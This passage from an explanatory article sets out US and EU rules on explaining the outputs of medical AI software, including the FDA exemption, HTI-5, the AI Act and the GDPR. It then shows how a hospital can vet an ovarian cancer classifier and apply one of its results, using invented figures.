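A supplier can write most of this information once. Only the information about the particular patient comes close to a case explanation, and the FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the program applied its logic to the patient. The FDA recommends this information but does not require it, so a supplier may make the basis for the program's output reviewable in another way. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now expects less detail than it did in 2022, which will please companies with complex or secret algorithms.

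In one FDA example, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs meets the criterion if it identifies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, explains how it set the order and shows which studies best match the patient. In another, a program that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient.

Another example that fails is a tool, similar to the woman's classifier, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but they don't adequately disclose which inputs it uses or whether the validation data were independent. They also don't tell the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation. A classifier that shows only "high risk" would fail for the same reasons.

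Software that fails the exemption test is a device, and the supplier can seek FDA clearance for it with or without case explanations. The supplier can therefore offer reasons or submit to review, and the law seldom requires both. An exempt product should come with an account of its basis, but the FDA has not checked its accuracy. A cleared product has been through the FDA, usually by the 510(k) route and without a clinical trial. In either case, the hospital has to examine the accuracy evidence itself.

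The exemption also assumes that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The experiments with heat maps and written explanations only weakly support that assumption. The statute is about what the supplier intends. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can really review the basis, but only in some cases.

For urgent decisions the FDA makes no such assumption. It does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and because automation bias increases when people have to act fast. An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, however much its supplier discloses. The FDA would leave alone a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident. (A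 corrected version of the guidance, issued on 29 January, removed two leftover references to urgency but kept this rule.)

### The end of a disclosure rule for health records

Many predictive tools reach American doctors through the hospital's record software, which must be federally certified for the hospital to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers such a tool has had to come with 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developers will monitor it.

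These duties end on 28 December 2026 under HTI-5, a rule published in October by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule also removes the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Clinicians probably did ignore the disclosures, but they don't read their laboratory's validation files either, and those files still protect patients. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and supervise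 software. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

For now, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every update. Without a list of each tool's inputs, hospitals would also find it hard to follow the rule against discrimination, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

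### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as "high-risk" if an independent body must assess it before sale, which applies to most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. Article 13 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people. The instructions must describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable", that is, if the system has any.

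Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools that may help, but it doesn't require a heat map or any other explanation of an individual case.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, makers of AI medical devices must follow EU medical device law, which requires clinical evidence but not an explanation for each case.

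Article 86 does give someone whom a decision seriously affects a right to have the organisation that made it explain what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But this right covers only the uses in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services. Annex III does not cover a classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the woman with bloating could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation of her "high risk" result.

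She might have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that objects on trade-secrecy grounds must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority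 or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who weighs an output against her own examination normally makes the decision herself, so the right would not apply. But the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a clinic that turned away every patient with a "low risk" score might well owe them an explanation, even if a doctor signed the letters. Both cases were about credit, and it is uncertain how far they extend to medicine.

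| Rule | What it requires | Does it require a case explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption, fourth criterion | A basis that the professional can review | Partly, and only if the supplier wants the exemption |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Documentation | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation and an output that users can interpret | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and override the system | No |
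| AI Act, Article 86 | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, for Annex III uses |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | An account of how the procedure used the person's data | Yes, for solely automated decisions |

Only two of the six rules require an explanation of the individual case, and both direct it to the patient, usually after the decision. None guarantees one to a doctor deciding how to act on a result.

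### Questions for the supplier

A hospital can ask for more than the law requires, and it has the most influence before signing the contract. In 2020, Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians that lists what a model predicts, for which patients, how well it performs, and when not to use it. In 2025, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) published a checklist for judging machine-learning studies in laboratory medicine. It also covers details that a general fact sheet can miss, such as how the laboratory made the measurements and how much they vary.

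For the ovarian cancer classifier, the hospital might ask for the following, in this order:

| Ask for | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended population | Women over 50 with new abdominal symptoms in general practice | Adult women |
| Inputs | A full list, with units, assays and what happens when a value is missing | Data from the patient's record |
| External validation | Counts of right and wrong results at hospitals that supplied no training data | An AUC from held-back cases |
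| Calibration | Predicted and observed cancer rates at each level of risk | A statement that the model is accurate |
| Subgroup results | Counts by age, ethnic group and conditions such as endometriosis | Percentages without counts |
| Known failures | A list, with the tests that revealed them | None reported |
| Version control | Notice of each update, with new results before it goes live | Automatic updates |
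| Monitoring | Who compares outputs with outcomes, how often, and what would make them switch it off | A promise to monitor performance |

The hospital should also have the supplier display the probability behind "high risk" and define in writing what counts as ovarian cancer.

Counts matter because a percentage does not show how many cases it is based on. If the classifier detected 18 of 20 cancers in women of South Asian origin, its sensitivity in that group was 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, the range would be 85% to 93%. A supplier with only 20 such cases is not at fault, but the hospital should monitor the classifier's performance in that group more closely after installation.

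The laboratory questions can reveal problems that the supplier has not thought of. CA-125 assays from different manufacturers can give different results for the same blood. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on one assay and the hospital uses another that reads 20% lower. A woman whose level would be 42 on the first assay would have a level of about 34 on the second, just under the usual limit of 35, and the classifier may underestimate her risk. The same can happen years after installation if the laboratory switches assays, so laboratory staff need to know which classifiers depend on their results.

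Once the answers are satisfactory, the hospital can run the classifier silently, recording its outputs for real patients without showing them to the clinicians treating those patients. This tests the classifier on local records and assays without letting its outputs influence the outcomes. If 3% of the women have cancer, a hospital needs 2,000 of them to see about 60 cancers. If the classifier detected 51 of those, its sensitivity would be 85%, with a plausible range of 74% to 92%. A small hospital that sees 200 such women a year would need ten years to reach that number, so it would do better to pool its results with others.

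None of these questions is a request for a case explanation. If the product supplies one anyway, the hospital should ask which method produces it, what reference group it uses and how the developers tested its faithfulness. It is also worth requiring a test screen where staff can change an input and rerun the classifier.

### Working through one result

Suppose the hospital has done all this and the 61-year-old woman comes in for the first time. The classifier will give a probability and list the inputs that contributed most to it. The hospital's fact sheet describes the silent run and warns that the classifier counts every earlier referral to a cancer clinic, whatever the reason. The figures that follow are invented.

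1. *Check that the patient fits the intended population.* The fact sheet specifies women over 50 with new abdominal symptoms and no previous ovarian cancer, which describes her, and none of her inputs is missing. An explanation changes nothing here. If she were 44, the doctor should set the output aside, however sensible its reasons looked.
2. *Judge first.* In experiments this made doctors defer less without clearly making them more accurate, but it gives the doctor something to compare the output with. She puts the chance of cancer at 1% before the blood test and gives a CA-125 of 90 a likelihood ratio of 10, so she writes down 9%. She plans an ultrasound scan, which British guidelines recommend for a woman with such symptoms and a level of 35 or more.
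3. *Compare.* The classifier gives 30%. In the silent run, about 30% of women with that output had cancer, so she has no right to dismiss it. But she would order the scan at 9% and at 30% alike, so she orders it straight away. An explanation still changes nothing.
4. *Look for known causes of error.* The explanation puts "cancer clinic referral" at the top. The notes show that the referral was three years ago, for a breast lump that proved harmless. On the test screen she removes the referral and runs the classifier again, and it gives 8%. *Here the explanation changes the estimate she works from, though not yet what she does.*
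5. *Seek an independent test.* The scan is normal. If it detects 85% of cancers and is normal in 90% of women without cancer, a normal scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 / 0.90, or 0.17. It lowers a probability of 30% to 7%, and one of 8% to 1.4%. Suppose her clinic refers women to a specialist if the risk is still 3% or more after the scan. At 7% the woman would be referred, but at 1.4% the doctor repeats the CA-125 test in a few weeks and looks for other causes of the bloating. *Here the explanation changes the action.*
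6. *Record why.* She notes her own estimate, the output and the software version, the old referral, the second run and the scan result. The explanation goes into the record too, but the decision is already made.

The explanation was useful because it pointed to a fact the doctor could check in the notes, and she could confirm that fact's effect by running the classifier again. She might have found the old referral without the explanation, since the fact sheet had warned her to look. But she would probably have missed the referral if the sheet had listed more known failures, or if nobody had discovered this one.

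A different explanation could have led to the opposite decision. Suppose the top item had been "mother had ovarian cancer", from a letter the doctor had not seen. The woman confirms it. The doctor now knows that her own estimate of 9% left out something important, and she has no reason to reject the 30%. After the normal scan the risk is 7%, so she refers the woman to a specialist.

If the explanation had listed only "CA-125, age, bloating", it would have added nothing to what the doctor had already used. She would still have had two conflicting estimates, with better evidence for the classifier's from the silent run. The sensible course would then be to refer the woman, or at least ask a specialist, since missing a cancer would do more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

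### What the records are for

Doctors' notes on why they overrode an output can help more than the patient concerned. For example, if doctors overrode 40 outputs in a year and 30 of the notes mention referrals to other cancer clinics, the hospital can ask the supplier to change the referral input. The notes should also cover the outputs that doctors accepted, because without those the hospital can't work out how often overriding was the right decision.

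Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what people can learn from such records. In an American pilot scheme, AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The public learned this only because the government had kept records and campaigners obtained documents about the scheme through a lawsuit.

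Most of the bedside steps take time that a clinician may not have. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night can check that the patient fits the intended population and can examine him, but she can't rerun the software with altered inputs or wait days for another test. The hospital therefore has to do more beforehand. It can choose the alert threshold from its own silent run, decide how staff should respond, and print on each alert how often such alerts have been right on that ward. If 12% of them are right, a quick examination and a blood test may be a proportionate response, but giving antibiotics after every alert would treat about seven people without sepsis for each person with it.
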